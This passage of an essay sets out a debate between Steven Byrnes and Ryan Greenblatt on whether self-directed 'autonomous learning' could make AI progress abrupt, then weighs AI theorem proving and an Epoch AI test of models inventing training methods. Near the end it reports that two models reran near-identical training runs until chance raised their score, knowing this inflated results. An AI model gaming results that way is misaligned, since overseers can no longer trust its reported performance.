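Steven Byrnes, who imagined a designer called Ev, replied that Pope's list leaves out what he calls autonomous learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. Its weights kept improving for as long as it trained, without new data from people. A group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper likewise come out with more and better mathematics than they had before.

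In 2023, Byrnes saw no equivalent of this autonomous learning in language models. In his view, they could do clever things within a context, but nobody knew how to keep improving their weights indefinitely. He proposed that progress could become abrupt once autonomous learning worked reliably, because AlphaZero had needed only days to pass the best humans and a general method would affect every subject at once.

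Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, didn't think autonomous learning was special. He argued that as long as good text is plentiful, developers will prefer ordinary training if it gives more ability for the same computation. Autonomous learning would matter if data ran out, or if someone suddenly found a far more efficient version. But a sudden large improvement in any method would speed up progress, and he saw no particular reason to expect one here. He guessed that a lab could develop a version that needs less than 100 times as much computation as ordinary training, and perhaps only five times as much. He thought models could already improve at theorem proving by practicing against themselves, though much more slowly than people do.

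Byrnes responded by comparing two ways a person could spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. They could read randomly chosen papers for exactly one second per word, or they could follow promising leads, stop to think, and reread whatever was confusing. The second is obviously better. Greenblatt agreed that it is better for a person, but for the AI systems of the time, he would still have spent most of the computation on predicting text, followed by a smaller amount of other training.

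Greenblatt and Byrnes were partly arguing about different things, since Greenblatt was asking how best to use existing models and Byrnes was asking what a better learner could do. Byrnes also thought that changing a model's weights can achieve things that filling its context cannot. He suggested that no sequence of sights and sounds could give someone a deep understanding of chemistry in ten minutes. The reply was that developers can usually train into the weights whatever a model works out in its context.

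Another participant pointed out that a system can teach itself only if it is better at telling good answers from bad ones than at producing good ones, which seems to be the condition that matters most. Such a system can make many attempts, keep the best and train on them. Games allow this because the rules determine who won, and so does much of mathematics, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

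### New theorems and a missing training method

AI systems have since proved theorems that were not in their training data, including some that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. This supports Greenblatt's expectation about mathematics and refutes the idea that a language model can only recombine answers it has already seen.

It is less clear that this counts as autonomous learning in Byrnes's sense. A model may find a proof within a long context and be no better at mathematics afterward, until a developer trains it on the result. Counting bits doesn't help decide the question, because a theorem follows from its axioms, so an ideal reasoner who knew the axioms would gain no information from the proof. Real mathematicians may still learn a great deal from it. Measuring the inner loop in bits therefore overlooks its ability to work out the consequences of what the system already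 knows, which is one of the most valuable things it can do.

AI research is a harder case because checking an idea can take days of experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

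GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much slower its method made training. Even this gain seems to have come from techniques the model already knew. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they recognized this would inflate the results.

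At first sight this supports Byrnes. The models had plenty of computation and could run their own experiments, yet they didn't build up new knowledge the way a research group does. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise describes agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and struggling where it isn't. The TTT-Discover result fits this pattern, since a program's speed is easy to measure.

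But the test measures more than learning. Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still didn't fully match the human method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Since these models didn't need to discover the idea, some of the difficulty must be in running experiments well. This is also only one test against one method, which Epoch AI chose after the method had succeeded. Most human researchers given 3,000 hours of processor time probably wouldn't have invented it either.

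Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. That looks more like the steady improvement Greenblatt expected than the sudden change Byrnes described, though a sudden change would not show up in the scores until someone had found the missing method. A more direct test of Byrnes's claim would be to let an agent do open-ended research for a month, keeping everything it learned, and then compare its discoveries in the last week with those of an identical agent that started that week with no memory of the first three weeks.
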